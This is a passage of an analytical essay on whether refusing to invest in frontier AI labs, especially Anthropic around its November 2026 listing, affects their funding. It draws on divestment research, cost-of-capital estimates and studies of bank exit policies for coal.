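The replacement rate measures dollars, but how much a missing dollar matters depends on how much other money the lab has. In 2021, $2 million would have rented chips that Anthropic had little other money to pay for. At the end of September 2026, it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Of its roughly $895 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion fell due over the following year, so it could have paid those bills nearly twice over without selling any shares in November.

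Anthropic's current revenue would not cover the later payments, even if all of it went to suppliers. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that about $447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030, which leaves about $116 billion a year after the first year. The Straits Times puts the company's annualised revenue at the end of October at $81 billion. However, Anthropic is growing very fast, so its revenue may soon be higher.

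Some of the commitments are also less firm than the total implies. Infobae reports that $213.8 billion depends on conditions such as financing and permits, or on contracts that allow early termination. For example, Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from March 2027, but it has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Mint puts further plans outside the total at $150 billion to $175 billion, though these have no fixed dollar commitments.

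Extra money in November 2026 therefore worked mostly as insurance. Much of it may go unspent if Anthropic's revenue keeps growing, but if growth stalls, it could determine whether the lab keeps its data centres in 2029.

It also gives the lab more choice in the meantime. Some of Anthropic's other funding is tied to particular equipment. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, summarising a report in Fortune, describes a deal that lets Anthropic pay for leased Broadcom equipment by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes. Google and AMD also tie some of their funding to equipment. Anthropic says a public offering could give it more freedom to choose its hardware and sources of money.

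Cash doesn't remove every constraint on a lab. When demand outgrew the computing capacity Anthropic had under contract, the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, which according to Infobae costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It had not reserved enough capacity early enough. A shortage of money was probably not the main reason for the purchase, since the company had more than $100 billion in hand at the time.

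A large reserve can even lower r, because a lab with plenty of cash can turn down a poor offer. That means a higher d, so less of any withheld money is replaced. But the shortfall also affects such a lab least. An investor who wants to know what he changed has to consider both how much of the money was replaced and how much the lab needed it.

### Where the displaced money goes

When an investor withholds a dollar from one lab, he puts it somewhere else. The investor who replaces that dollar has one less to spend on whatever he would otherwise have bought. If he would have bought a stake in a rival lab, that lab is a dollar short instead.

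The two invented cases can show how much this matters, because they can describe the same market. Suppose that investors see all frontier labs as interchangeable, and that for the labs taken together s is 2 and d is 0.5. One lab raises a share m of all the money, in this case a quarter. When it improves its terms, it attracts both new money and money that its rivals give up. The elasticity of the supply it faces is therefore

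(s + d × (1 − m)) / m = (2 + 0.5 × 0.75) / 0.25 = 9.5

and its own r is 0.95. Now an investor takes a dollar away from this lab and out of AI altogether. The lab loses 5 cents, but its rivals lose another 15, so the labs as a group are 20 cents short and the replacement rate for the group is 0.8.

A critic who thinks one particular lab is reckless should use a replacement rate of 0.95, while one who fears the race between labs should use 0.8, which makes the defence weaker against him. If the investor just moves his dollar to a rival lab, the labs as a group lose nothing. Other investors shift money back the other way, and every lab ends up with what it would have had anyway.

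Investors treat the labs as interchangeable to some extent. PoweredByAI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* (2026) found at least a dozen direct investors in OpenAI among the backers of Anthropic's $30 billion round in February, including Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund. It also found about a dozen investors that had backed only one of the two labs. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected most large institutions to spread their money across the big AI companies, much as an index fund would.

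The events of November 2026 suggest that the labs are far from perfect substitutes. Anthropic's offering left more than $400 billion of orders unfilled, and OpenAI was looking for $20 billion, less than a twentieth of that. If those orders had been real and the investors indifferent between labs, OpenAI could have closed its round very quickly. Investors had probably inflated many of the orders. Some orders came from people who can't easily buy shares in a private company, and others from investors who wanted Anthropic and did not want OpenAI at that price.

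Money withheld from the labs may end up in companies that fund them. On the day Anthropic set its price, the fund manager Harbor Capital launched a fund that holds companies linked to the lab. Asianet Newsable lists Amazon, Alphabet and Broadcom among its largest holdings, and all three have invested in Anthropic. An investor who refuses Anthropic's shares and buys this fund instead pays other shareholders, and he then owns part of the companies that helped to replace the money he withheld.

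## Estimating the effect on the lab's cost of capital

If an investor refuses to buy shares in a lab, others may buy them all but pay less for them. The lab then raises the same money on worse terms, and its cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract investors, goes up. For the market buyer and the index holder, whose shares somebody else would always own if they didn't, this is the main financial effect that staying away could have on the lab.

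Most economists who have studied the question looked at "green" investors who refuse to own polluting, or "brown", companies. Their estimates of the effect on the cost of capital range from less than half a basis point to 250 basis points a year (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point).

### Why the remaining investors want a higher return

Suppose ten equally rich investors each hold a tenth of a lab, and two of them decide to sell. The other eight now have to hold an eighth each, a quarter more than before. A bad year for the lab would hurt each of them more, so they will take the extra shares only if the price falls enough to give them a better return.

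*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models a whole market around this idea. Neutral investors will hold any company, while green investors hold only those that are clean or have paid a fixed cost to reform. A polluter reforms if that would raise its share price by more than the cost.

The equations and the main numerical example appear in a thesis that Zechner supervised, Schirnhofer's *The Effect of Tax financed Subsidies on Corporate Behaviour and Green Investment* (2010). Half the companies pollute, each share has an expected payout of 10, and reform costs 0.5 a share. The payouts of clean and polluting companies have a correlation of 0.5, so they tend to rise and fall together, but only loosely. If g is the fraction of investors who are green, and no company has reformed yet, the price of a polluter's share works out as

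price = 9.25 − 0.375 × g / (1 − g)

With no green investors, the price is 9.25 and a buyer expects a return of 8.1%. If a quarter of investors are green, the price falls to 9.125 and the expected return rises to 9.6%. The polluter's cost of capital rises by about 150 basis points, even though neutral investors buy every share.

At that point the first polluter reforms. Green investors do not yet own any company like it, so they would pay 9.625 for the diversification it offers, exactly 0.5 more than its current price. With fewer green investors than that, polluters pay more for capital but keep polluting.

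The threshold depends heavily on what the abstainers ask for. In the same example, it rises from 25% of investors to about 60% if reform costs twice as much. It also rises to about 60% if green investors object to only a quarter of companies, because neutral investors then have fewer unwanted shares to absorb. Heinkel and colleagues put the threshold above 20%, using numbers they considered realistic. At the time, green investors controlled at most 10% of funds.

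Frontier labs are a small part of the stock market, which raises the threshold for changing them by abstaining. The cost of reform varies much more, depending on what investors want. Accepting outside testing would be fairly cheap for a lab, while stopping work on frontier models would mean giving up most of its business. The model also leaves out the possibility that a company might respond by building less without otherwise changing what it does, which matters to critics of the AI race.

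### Why the estimates differ so much

The lowest estimate comes from Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. They reduce the problem to a short formula:

rise in cost of capital ≈ p × v × a / (1 − a) × (1 − c²)

Here p is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, v is the targeted companies' fraction of the market, a is the fraction of wealth held by investors who abstain, and c is the correlation between the returns of the targeted companies and those of the rest. Berk and van Binsbergen's 2023 slides use p = 6%, v = 27%, a = 2% and c = 0.93, which gives an effect of 0.44 basis points.

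The result is so small because of two of these inputs. With only 2% of wealth abstaining, everyone else has to hold only about 2% more of the targeted companies. And since the two groups of shares move almost together, a buyer can make room for the targeted shares by selling similar ones, which adds little new risk. Even if a third of investors abstained, the effect would be only 10.6 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen think abstainers would need more than 80% of the market to make a real difference. Heinkel and colleagues got a much larger effect mainly because they assumed that a quarter of investors abstain, that half the companies are targeted, and that the correlation between the two groups of shares is 0.5.

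Berk and van Binsbergen also checked their prediction against share prices. When companies joined an index of socially acceptable American companies, their share prices rose by an average of 0.24%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Their inputs describe a large basket of companies, but a single lab is harder to replace with a similar investment. The full formula also multiplies the result by the square of the company's volatility relative to the market's, which raises the figure for a company with unusually volatile shares. Suppose a hypothetical lab makes up 2% of the market, is three times as volatile as the market, and has a correlation of 0.5 with everything else. If 2% of investors abstain, its cost of capital rises by about 1.7 basis points, which is nearly four times the original figure but still tiny.

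In *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025) question Berk and van Binsbergen's assumption that every investor who does not abstain is ready to buy. Index funds don't buy more when someone else sells, and many supposedly active funds also stay close to an index. If investors with 15% of the wealth abstain and all the others share the extra stock, the others must increase their holdings by about 18%. If investors with only a tenth of the remaining wealth are willing to buy, they must increase theirs by about 176%.

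Cheng and colleagues simulated several such markets. With 5% of investors abstaining and half of the rest active, the most polluting companies paid an extra 1 to 2 basis points. With 15% abstaining and only a tenth of the rest active, they paid an extra 18 to 24 basis points, and their shares lost 2.8% to 6.3% of their value. When abstainers reached 30%, the companies paid an extra 41 to 49 basis points.

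The estimate therefore depends most on how readily other investors will buy, which also determines the replacement rate. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen argue that this responsiveness is low across the stock market, a view they call the inelastic markets hypothesis. They estimate that an extra dollar put into shares raises the value of the whole market by about five dollars, because so many funds have to keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares. The effect is smaller for a single company, since investors can switch to another company's shares more easily than they can leave the market. According to Cheng and colleagues, the evidence that Gabaix and Koijen survey suggests that each dollar invested in a company raises its value by about one dollar.

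If that applies to Anthropic, the market buyer's $10,000 adds about $10,000 to the company's market value, although the company receives none of the money. The shares reserved for staff equal roughly 15% of those already issued, so their total value rises by about $1,500. Economists infer such effects from large flows of money, and nobody could detect them in a single order.

The largest estimate comes from a 2009 study by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, which found that expected returns on "sin" stocks (shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies) were 250 basis points higher than on comparable shares. If abstaining investors caused the whole difference, they made capital far more expensive for these companies. But tobacco shareholders also faced the risk of ruinous lawsuits, and they would have wanted higher returns for that risk even if nobody had objected to the product.

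Cheng and colleagues model a case in which polluters also face large risks from climate policy. The standard deviation of expected returns across companies is then 107 to 155 basis points, of which green investors account for only 11 to 14, about a tenth. If abstention also explained a tenth of the sin premium, it would account for 25 basis points. Nobody knows whether the fraction is the same for tobacco, but the calculation shows that abstaining can have a modest effect even when the difference in returns is large.

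| Source | Investors who abstain | Effect in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen | 2% | 0.44 |
| Berk and van Binsbergen | 33% | 10.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 5%, half of the rest active | 1 to 2 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 15%, a tenth of the rest active | 18 to 24 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 30%, a tenth of the rest active | 41 to 49 |
| Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner's example | 25% | about 150 |
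| Hong and Kacperczyk | Not measured | 250, including any payment for risk |

The effect for a lab as large as Anthropic is probably somewhat above the low end of this range. Cheng and colleagues find that prices fall further when the excluded company is large, because its shares are harder for the remaining buyers to absorb. The effect also grows if the excluded companies share a risk, as AI companies do. But the 2% in Berk and van Binsbergen's calculation covers all socially conscious investing, and presumably fewer investors avoid AI labs specifically. A few basis points is a reasonable guess for the effect of abstention on today's scale. An effect of fifty basis points would probably require about a third of all investors to abstain.

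### What one and fifty basis points cost on $80 billion

Anthropic's base offering raised close to $80 billion for the company, which is a convenient sum for seeing what these numbers mean.

| | 1 basis point | 50 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Extra return owed each year on $80 billion | $8 million | $400 million |
| As a part of $81 billion in annualised revenue | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| As a part of $70 billion in computing bills due within a year | about an hour's worth | about two days' worth |

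Anthropic's existing owners bear the $400 million cost by giving up more of the company for the same money. The company itself makes no such payment, because shares carry no interest. In the simulations by Cheng and colleagues, a rise of nearly 50 basis points accompanied a 6% to 12.5% fall in the share price. At a price 10% below $83, Anthropic would have had to issue about 106 million more shares, roughly 0.8% of the company, to raise the same amount.

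A lab pays the extra cost of debt in cash. WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* reports that Anthropic has borrowed $6.2 billion. If it had to refinance it all at a rate 50 basis points higher, it would pay another $31 million a year.

A higher cost of capital can also change what a company builds, because managers use it to judge whether a project is worth the money. Suppose a lab raises the return it requires on new projects from 15% to 15.5%. Income due in two years is then worth 0.9% less to it today, and income due in ten years is worth 4.2% less. A data centre that was only just worth building at 15% would not be worth building at 15.5%.

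Few of Anthropic's projects can be that close to breaking even. Business Today gives its revenue as $4.58 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Head Topics reports that annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone. When forecasts can be wrong by that much in a month, an extra basis point won't change which projects go ahead, and even fifty would matter mainly for long-lived projects that the lab already doubted. A smaller increase would affect a lab with slower growth and less cash.

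### Whether dearer capital makes a harmful company worse

Hartzmark and Shue (2024), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, argue that raising a company's cost of capital can backfire on the abstaining investor. A polluting company often has a choice between continuing a dirty process that earns money now and investing in a cleaner one that pays off later. A higher cost of capital makes future earnings worth less today, so it favours the dirty process.

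They compare an insurer, Travelers, with Martin Marietta, which supplies heavy building materials. Travelers emitted about 33,000 tonnes of carbon in 2021, so eliminating all its emissions would do little for the climate. Martin Marietta emitted 5.1 million tonnes, even after investing in cleaner ways to make cement. If a shortage of money pushed it to undo the efficiency gains it made since 2016, its emissions would rise by about 30 times Travelers' total.

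Hartzmark and Shue then look for the same pattern across many companies, using events that made capital cheaper or more expensive. One such event was a change in investors' demand for dividend-paying shares, which affects a company's cost of capital without directly affecting its factories. Heavy polluters became cleaner when capital got cheaper, and dirtier when it got more expensive, especially if they were close to financial distress. Companies that were already clean barely changed.

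These events had nothing to do with ethical investors, so applying the results to divestment assumes that companies respond to a higher cost of capital in the same way whatever its cause. Hartzmark and Shue also measure emissions relative to output, and they accept that an investor who simply wants dirty companies to produce less may reach a different conclusion. They don't claim that sustainable investing does harm overall.

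Whether their reasoning applies to a frontier lab depends on what the investor fears. Safety testing takes money and time now, while much of the benefit comes later and may not go to the lab. A lab short of money may release a model early to start earning from it. It may also accept investors it would once have refused, as Anthropic did when Amodei decided to seek money from the Gulf. An investor who mainly fears carelessness therefore has reason to worry that a higher cost of capital would make things worse.

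Building more powerful models, by contrast, takes enormous spending on chips and data centres before any revenue arrives. The possibly harmful project is therefore the one that is slow to pay off, and a higher cost of capital makes it less attractive. An investor who mainly fears the scale and speed of AI development can accept all of Hartzmark and Shue's findings about cement and still expect abstention to help, if only a little.

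Financial distress also matters more in these results than it would for Anthropic, which has a large cash reserve. A struggling rival with less cash would be more like the companies studied. But even that rival would differ from a cement maker if it were growing fast, because its investors would be paying for future growth. It couldn't satisfy them for long by cutting investment and relying more on its old models.

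### Refusing shares or holding them on conditions

In Heinkel and colleagues' model, green investors can change a polluter only because they will buy its shares if it reforms. An investor who would never own a frontier lab, however it behaved, offers it no such reward. In *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2022), Alex Edmans, Doron Levit and Jan Schneemeier compare blanket exclusion with "tilting", or holding a company in a harmful industry if it has taken steps to reduce the harm.

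The drawback of tilting is that the investor's money helps the company grow. Suppose a lab would grow by 5% with money from conditional investors, and its harm is proportional to its size. If the lab has to adopt safeguards that reduce the harm by 20% to get that money, total harm falls by 16%. If the safeguards reduce the harm by only 3%, total harm rises by nearly 2%, and refusing to invest would have been better. Tilting therefore depends on safeguards that reduce harm by more than the growth increases it, and on investors being able to check that the lab has adopted them.

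*Tilting the wrong firms* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2026) gives some evidence that the reward exists. The study covered 9,130 companies in 77 countries and separated their social and environmental promises from what they achieved. Among companies that were starting to improve, a one-standard-deviation increase in ownership by responsible investors was associated with a 27.3 basis point fall in the cost of equity. On $80 billion, that would be about $218 million a year. The companies also set more ambitious goals and later made progress towards them, although this does not prove that the investors were the reason.

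Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023), however, report that socially responsible funds choose better-behaved companies but do not significantly change how companies behave. Bams and van der Kroft reply that improvements take years, so studies of short periods will miss them. *Influence without Activism* finds that companies cut their emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of their shares, which supports the more hopeful view. The funds did not seem to achieve this through shareholder proposals or votes against directors. Managers may have been trying to please their existing shareholders, in which case a sympathetic shareholder would have some influence even if she never spoke up.

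Shareholders can also try to change a company by voting. *Exit versus Voice* (Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, 2022) argues that voting generally works better than selling. For example, shareholders might vote on safety measures that would cost a lab $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of harm to other people. Someone who owns a millionth of the lab would lose $1,000 if the measures passed. If hers is the deciding vote, she is choosing between that $1,000 and a net gain to society of $2 billion, so she needs only a little concern for others to vote yes. If she sells her shares instead, she has almost no effect on the price, and her vote may go to someone who cares less.

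This argument works only if a majority of shareholders have at least some concern for others and management has to obey their vote. Shares in a lab do not always carry a vote. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), the seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock received shares that generally have no voting rights. The index holder may have a vote in principle but leave it to the fund manager. An investor who says he holds shares to influence the lab should therefore know what he can vote on and whether he has ever voted.

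Berk and van Binsbergen recommend voting too, but they also favour funding worthwhile projects that ordinary investors would reject. Suppose a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour needs $100 million and will earn $12 million a year. Investors who want 15% would pay only $80 million, so they turn it down. Someone who accepts 12% can pay the full $100 million, and the company exists because of him. Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021), in *Impact investing*, estimate that people who put money into venture funds with a social purpose make sacrifices of about this size, accepting expected returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower.

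Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp develop this idea in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, where responsible investors change production by offering companies money on terms that purely commercial investors would not match. In *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, Daniel Green and Benjamin Roth warn that investors who simply want to own good companies tend to compete with commercial investors for projects that would have gone ahead anyway, and that they do more good by looking for projects that need their money.

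The early backer can test his own investment this way. If he accepted a lower return than venture capital firms were demanding, he may have funded something that would not otherwise have happened, which is a reason to think his money mattered, for better or worse. But if Anthropic could have got a better price elsewhere, as Tallinn thought possible, the founders made the sacrifice.

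## Checking the estimate against past divestment campaigns and lending bans

Investors have refused money to companies many times, including over apartheid, the killings in Darfur and climate change. Economists have studied the effects, and their findings provide some evidence for checking the guess that abstention on today's scale adds a few basis points to a lab's cost of capital.

The effects seem to depend mainly on the kind of money withheld. When campaigners got investors to sell shares, prices usually moved little. When banks stopped lending, some borrowers went to other banks, but many coal companies could not.

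### What happened when investors sold shares

In the 1980s, many American universities, churches and pension funds sold their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. The best-known study of this boycott is a 1999 paper by Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan. They used event studies, which measure how much a share price moved around an announcement beyond what the market's movement would predict. If the market falls 2% on the day of the news, and a company that normally moves with the market falls 3%, the estimated effect of the news is a 1% fall.

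Teoh, Welch and Wazzan found no discernible effect on the value of the companies or on South Africa's financial markets. One reason was that most of these companies did very little of their business in South Africa. Another, which they suggested in a passage quoted by Nairobi Law Monthly, was that the boycott mostly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries". The market buyer and the index holder make much the same argument about their own shares.

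A result like this rules out a large effect but not a small one. Suppose investors value a company as a stream of payouts that grows forever, and they require a return five percentage points above the payouts' growth rate. If the required return rises by 3 basis points, the share price falls by about 0.6%, which is less than many shares move on an ordinary day. Investors who see a campaign coming may also sell before the announcement, so the event study can miss part of the fall. The South African result therefore fits Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate of half a basis point, but it would also fit an estimate several times higher.

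The Sudan campaign targeted foreign companies that did business there during the government's war in Darfur. *When Does a Stock Boycott Work?* (2020) examines institutional investors' trades in four of these companies, all from emerging markets, between 2001 and 2012. Fewer institutions held the shares as the campaign intensified. This is decent evidence that a campaign can persuade investors to sell, although the sample is small. But the campaign also intensified when the news from Darfur was bad, and investors with no moral objection might have sold then for fear of sanctions. Even if the campaign caused every sale, somebody bought the shares, so the fall in institutional ownership doesn't show that the companies found it harder to raise money.

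In 2018, Irish legislators voted to make the state's investment fund sell its fossil-fuel holdings. According to a research summary from the Kellogg School of Management, American companies lost significant value in the week of the announcement, when news of it spread widely on Twitter. The fund did not sell until a month later, and then sold only a small number of shares. Share prices also fell for cement companies and airlines, which Ireland was not divesting from, but not for companies that had been praised for their plans to cut emissions.

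Investors seem to have taken the announcement as a sign that governments would get tougher on carbon, since the sale itself can hardly explain this pattern. The researchers found similar falls after the other divestment announcements that spread most widely online. But an announcement may go viral because it arrives alongside other bad news for polluters, and an event study would then measure their combined effect rather than the effect of the announcement alone.

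### The argument from stigma

Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury had expected something like the Irish result. In a 2013 report for the Smith School at Oxford, they accepted that selling fossil-fuel shares would do little direct damage, because other investors would buy them. They thought stigma was the greater threat to the companies. A company with a bad name may find it harder to recruit staff, win contracts and keep politicians on its side. Lenders and shareholders may then want better terms because they expect trouble. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury also looked at earlier campaigns, including those over tobacco, South Africa and Darfur, and noted that restrictive laws followed nearly all of them.

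If they are right, an investor's refusal can matter even at a replacement rate of 1. The lab would get the same amount of money from somebody else, but the refusal would have helped change how people see the lab.

The Irish evidence supports the argument's claim that an announcement can lower prices when hardly anyone has sold. It is weaker evidence that stigma lowers them, because a vote in a national parliament is political news in a way that a decision by a university or a private investor is not. The fall in cement and airline shares also suggests that investors were worried about future policy rather than the reputation of the companies Ireland had named.

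The claim about laws is even harder to test. Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986, after years of divestment, but Americans who were angry about apartheid were pressing for both at once. Divestment may have helped to pass the law, or the law might have passed at the same time without it, and we can't observe what would have happened if everybody had kept their shares. And if investors had expected the boycott to lead to costly restrictions on the companies, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan should have been more likely to find a fall in their share prices.

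### What happened when banks stopped lending to coal companies

If withholding money works anywhere, it should work when a bank refuses a company a new loan, because the refusal deprives the company of cash, unlike a sale of its existing shares.

Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied 82 banks that issued 126 policy statements between 2014 and 2021 promising to limit their lending to coal. These banks had previously supplied about 60% of the coal industry's debt. Their debt data covered 486 parent companies that mined or burned about three quarters of the world's coal, and included 7,023 loans and 12,886 bonds issued from 2005 to 2021.

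Some of the promises restricted very little, so Green and Vallee scored each policy from 0 to 1 by how many typical kinds of coal financing it banned. MUFG, a Japanese bank, scored 0.14 because it ruled out little besides new coal power plants and mountaintop-removal mines. Barclays scored 0.93 because it also planned to drop companies that got more than a set fraction of their revenue from coal, and to lower that fraction over time.

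They then worked out how exposed each company was:

exposure = sum over banks of (fraction of the company's past financing from the bank × strength of the bank's policy)

An imaginary company that had raised 60% of its money through Barclays and 40% through MUFG would have an exposure of 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.14, or about 0.61, once both policies had taken full effect. The funding shares come from 2009 to 2013, before the policies existed, so a company could not lower its exposure by switching banks after the bans began.

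Green and Vallee report that an increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ) reduced annual debt issuance by about 20%. The effect was stronger for small companies, mining companies and those that did little besides coal. Affected companies did not make up the difference through new relationships with banks that had no coal policy, and they did not issue more shares.

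The 20% is probably too high as a measure of lost dollars. Coal companies raise no debt in many years, and since zero has no logarithm, Green and Vallee used the logarithm of one plus the amount borrowed. The resulting percentage depends partly on whether the money is counted in dollars or in millions of dollars. Their easier result to interpret is that a company with one standard deviation more exposure was 3.2 percentage points less likely to raise any debt in a given year, a fall of 5.6% from the usual rate. When companies did borrow, the amounts did not change significantly. If the amounts really stayed the same, average borrowing fell by closer to 6% than 20%.

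Even 6% matters if it leads plants to close, and there is evidence that it did. After 2015, coal plants whose owners were one standard deviation more exposed were 41% more likely to close in a given year, though exposure had not predicted closures before then. Plants that stayed open also emitted less, but Green and Vallee had emissions data for only 396 sites in the United States, the European Union and Australia.

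The working paper that became *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (2025) estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of emissions from coal plants. That figure left out emissions from whatever replaced the coal power, and the working paper suggested halving it to be cautious. The published version put the reduction in emissions from energy production at 0.62 gigatons.

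### Whether the banks caused the decline

Coal was in trouble in many countries regardless of banks' ethical objections, because gas and renewable power had become cheaper and governments had tightened their rules. A bank might also have found it easy to give up coal because its coal customers were already shrinking.

Green and Vallee controlled for much of this by comparing companies in the same country in the same year, and by allowing for separate trends among companies of different sizes. A new national carbon tax or a fall in the local gas price would affect all the companies being compared. They also compared banks that served the same company in the same year. Banks with strong policies cut their financing more than the others did, which is hard to explain if the company simply wanted less money.

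Before the policies, borrowing had grown slightly faster at the companies that would later be more exposed than at other companies, so the more exposed companies were not already in decline. The remaining weakness is that five banks account for 88% of the weight in the estimate. If those banks' customers shared some other problem after 2015, the result could be misleading.

In a 2021 paper, Theodor Cojoianu and colleagues studied new fundraising by oil and gas companies in 33 countries from 2000 to 2015. Oil and gas companies raised less money in countries where investors had made more divestment pledges. But financial institutions in countries with many pledges and strict environmental policies increased their funding of oil and gas companies abroad, so some of the money stayed in the industry.

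This comparison is looser than the one for coal because it is between whole countries. In countries where investors make many pledges, voters may also dislike drilling and governments may tax it. Timing is also a problem, because the oil price collapsed in 2014 and 2015, just as the divestment movement was growing. A worldwide price fall affects every country, but it hurts those with expensive oil most.

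Institutions that promise to withhold money don't always do so. Green and Vallee cite research by Haushalter and colleagues on earlier bank policies against mountaintop mining, which found no sign that the banks had reduced their lending to the targeted companies. They also cite Sastry and colleagues, who found that banks with broad climate commitments divested no more than other banks. Before citing a campaign as proof that abstention fails, an investor should check that the participants did abstain.

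### When borrowers found other banks

Operation Choke Point had a different outcome. From 2012 to 2017, the US Department of Justice pressed certain banks to drop customers in industries it considered prone to fraud and money laundering, such as payday lending. In *Defunding Controversial Industries*, Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024) tracked these customers using loan records that banks submit to regulators.

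The banks lent less to these companies and ended relationships with some of them, as the department wanted. But most of the companies replaced all the lost credit at other banks, so their replacement rate was close to 1. Their investment and performance did not change. One of the researchers, Pablo Slutzky, told Smith Brain Trust (2024), a publication of the University of Maryland's business school, that the new loans had the same amounts and interest rates as the old ones.

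The study has an advantage over the research on coal because the pressure came from the government, so the banks were less likely to be dropping customers they already wanted to lose. Green and Vallee also could see which banks took part in each deal but not always how much each bank supplied, so they may have missed some replacement by banks that already worked with the company.

The most obvious difference between the two cases is how many lenders left. Choke Point affected a subset of banks. If banks that supply 10% of an industry's credit leave, the rest can replace it by lending 11% more, but if the share is 60%, they have to lend 150% more. Not all the coal banks stopped lending completely, so 150% overstates the gap, but it was still far too large for a few willing competitors to fill easily. In a University of Rochester article about their Choke Point study, the researchers take the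 same view, that such restrictions fail unless they are broad and coordinated.

The loans also differed. A coal plant can run for decades, and the banks that arrange its financing need to know a great deal about the project, the local market and the owner. A company that loses such a bank has to persuade a new one to learn all this. A smaller loan to an ordinary business is easier to move to another bank.

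Publicity probably also played a part. The Department of Justice did not disclose which banks it was pressing, and their competitors had no particular reason to fear taking on the customers those banks dropped. The coal policies were public, and activists and investors were pressing other banks to adopt them. A bank that took on a coal company in 2020 had to consider whether anyone would refinance the loan in 2027. Kevin Ball, the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, said in 2020 that "our banking relationships are strong". By 2023, as Green and Vallee also record, he was saying that it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding".

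### How much of this applies to an AI lab

The calculation for the banks also applies to investors in a lab. If investors who supply a fraction a of the money leave, the others have to increase their funding by a fraction a / (1 − a) to replace it, as in Berk and van Binsbergen's formula.

| Who stays away | Fraction of the money | Increase needed from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The IPO subscriber | 0.001% of the base offering | 0.001% |
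| The early backer | 8% of the first round | 9% |
| The seven technology companies in Anthropic's private placement | 22% of what Anthropic raised in November 2026 | 28% |
| Banks with coal policies | 60% of coal debt, if all had stopped | 150% |

By this measure, the evidence on coal does not weaken the IPO subscriber's defence. Her case is much closer to Operation Choke Point, because buyers whose orders were rationed would take up her shares, much as other banks took over the lending.

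The early backer's case is less clear. His 8% is similar in size to a loan that other lenders could absorb. But first-round money comes from a handful of people who have to understand the founders and their plans, which makes it more like a loan for a coal plant. The lending studies can't settle whether the founders would have replaced him quickly or spent months looking, but they do show that a specific lender can be hard to replace even when plenty of money is available.

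The table also shows that the defence weakens as more people abstain. If nobody else has left, withdrawing 1% of the money means the others must give about 1% more to replace it. If 60% has already gone, withdrawing another 1% of the original total raises the required increase from 150% to about 156%, over six times as large a rise. An investor who is easy to replace today can therefore become hard to replace later, even if his stake stays the same.

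For Anthropic in late 2026, most of the other differences from coal favour the defence. Coal companies depend heavily on debt, while Anthropic raises most of its money by selling shares, which thousands of investors can buy without having a relationship with it. Green and Vallee expect exit policies to do little to companies that need little outside money, and Anthropic already had a large cash reserve. Its revenue was also growing very fast, whereas coal companies sought loans when many people doubted that their plants would last long enough for the loans to be repaid. Refusing to invest would have hurt OpenAI more easily, since it was still looking for investors.

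The coal evidence applies better to the companies that build data centres for the labs. They borrow large sums over many years, often for particular sites, and some were already struggling to raise money in October 2026. If most of the banks that lend to them adopted strict policies, the builders might well be unable to find other lenders, and the labs would get less computing capacity or pay more for it. These policies would also hit hospitals, universities and everyone else who uses the same data centres, unless the banks wrote them as precisely as Barclays did.

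A few large suppliers also matter more to the labs than any ordinary shareholder does. Google and Amazon have supplied Anthropic with both money and computing capacity, and another investor's cash would not immediately replace the chips. The replaceability defence is therefore weakest for these investors, but they are also unlikely to withdraw for moral reasons, because the lab is a paying customer.

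Public opinion is the hardest part of these cases to apply to frontier labs. Banks gave up coal when activists, investors and some regulators all wanted them to, and when a coal company's customers could buy power from other sources. People don't agree in this way about frontier labs. Those who fear AI disagree about whether to shun the most careful lab or support it, and others think the fears are nonsense. Banks that refused to deal with labs might also face a political backlash. Operation Choke Point ended after criticism from Congress and lawsuits that accused regulators of intimidation.

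Stigma could still hurt a lab in a way it could not hurt a coal mine, because a lab depends on a small number of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. If a campaign made them ashamed of their employer, the lab might have to pay them more or lose them. This seems plausible, but nobody has shown that divestment would cause that shame, and researchers already hear many warnings about AI that have nothing to do with investors.

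### Campaigns to keep money from AI companies

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how any campaign to withhold capital has affected a frontier lab, either in 2025 or around Anthropic's listing in November 2026. The success of the offering shows that any opposition was too weak to stop Anthropic from raising a record sum, but it doesn't show how much the company would have raised without opposition.

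A modest effect would have been almost impossible to detect. If campaigners had persuaded the investors behind 1% of the orders not to invest, the remaining orders would still have totalled about six times the base offering, and the price might have been the same.

Protests after the listing would be just as hard to assess. Suppose Anthropic's shares typically move by 4% in a day. A researcher looking at one company on one day would want to see a fall of about 8%, or roughly $88 billion in market value, before ruling out chance. A campaign could cost the company far less than that and still matter. Studies of South Africa or coal can average over many companies, but there are only a few frontier labs, and most have no share price.

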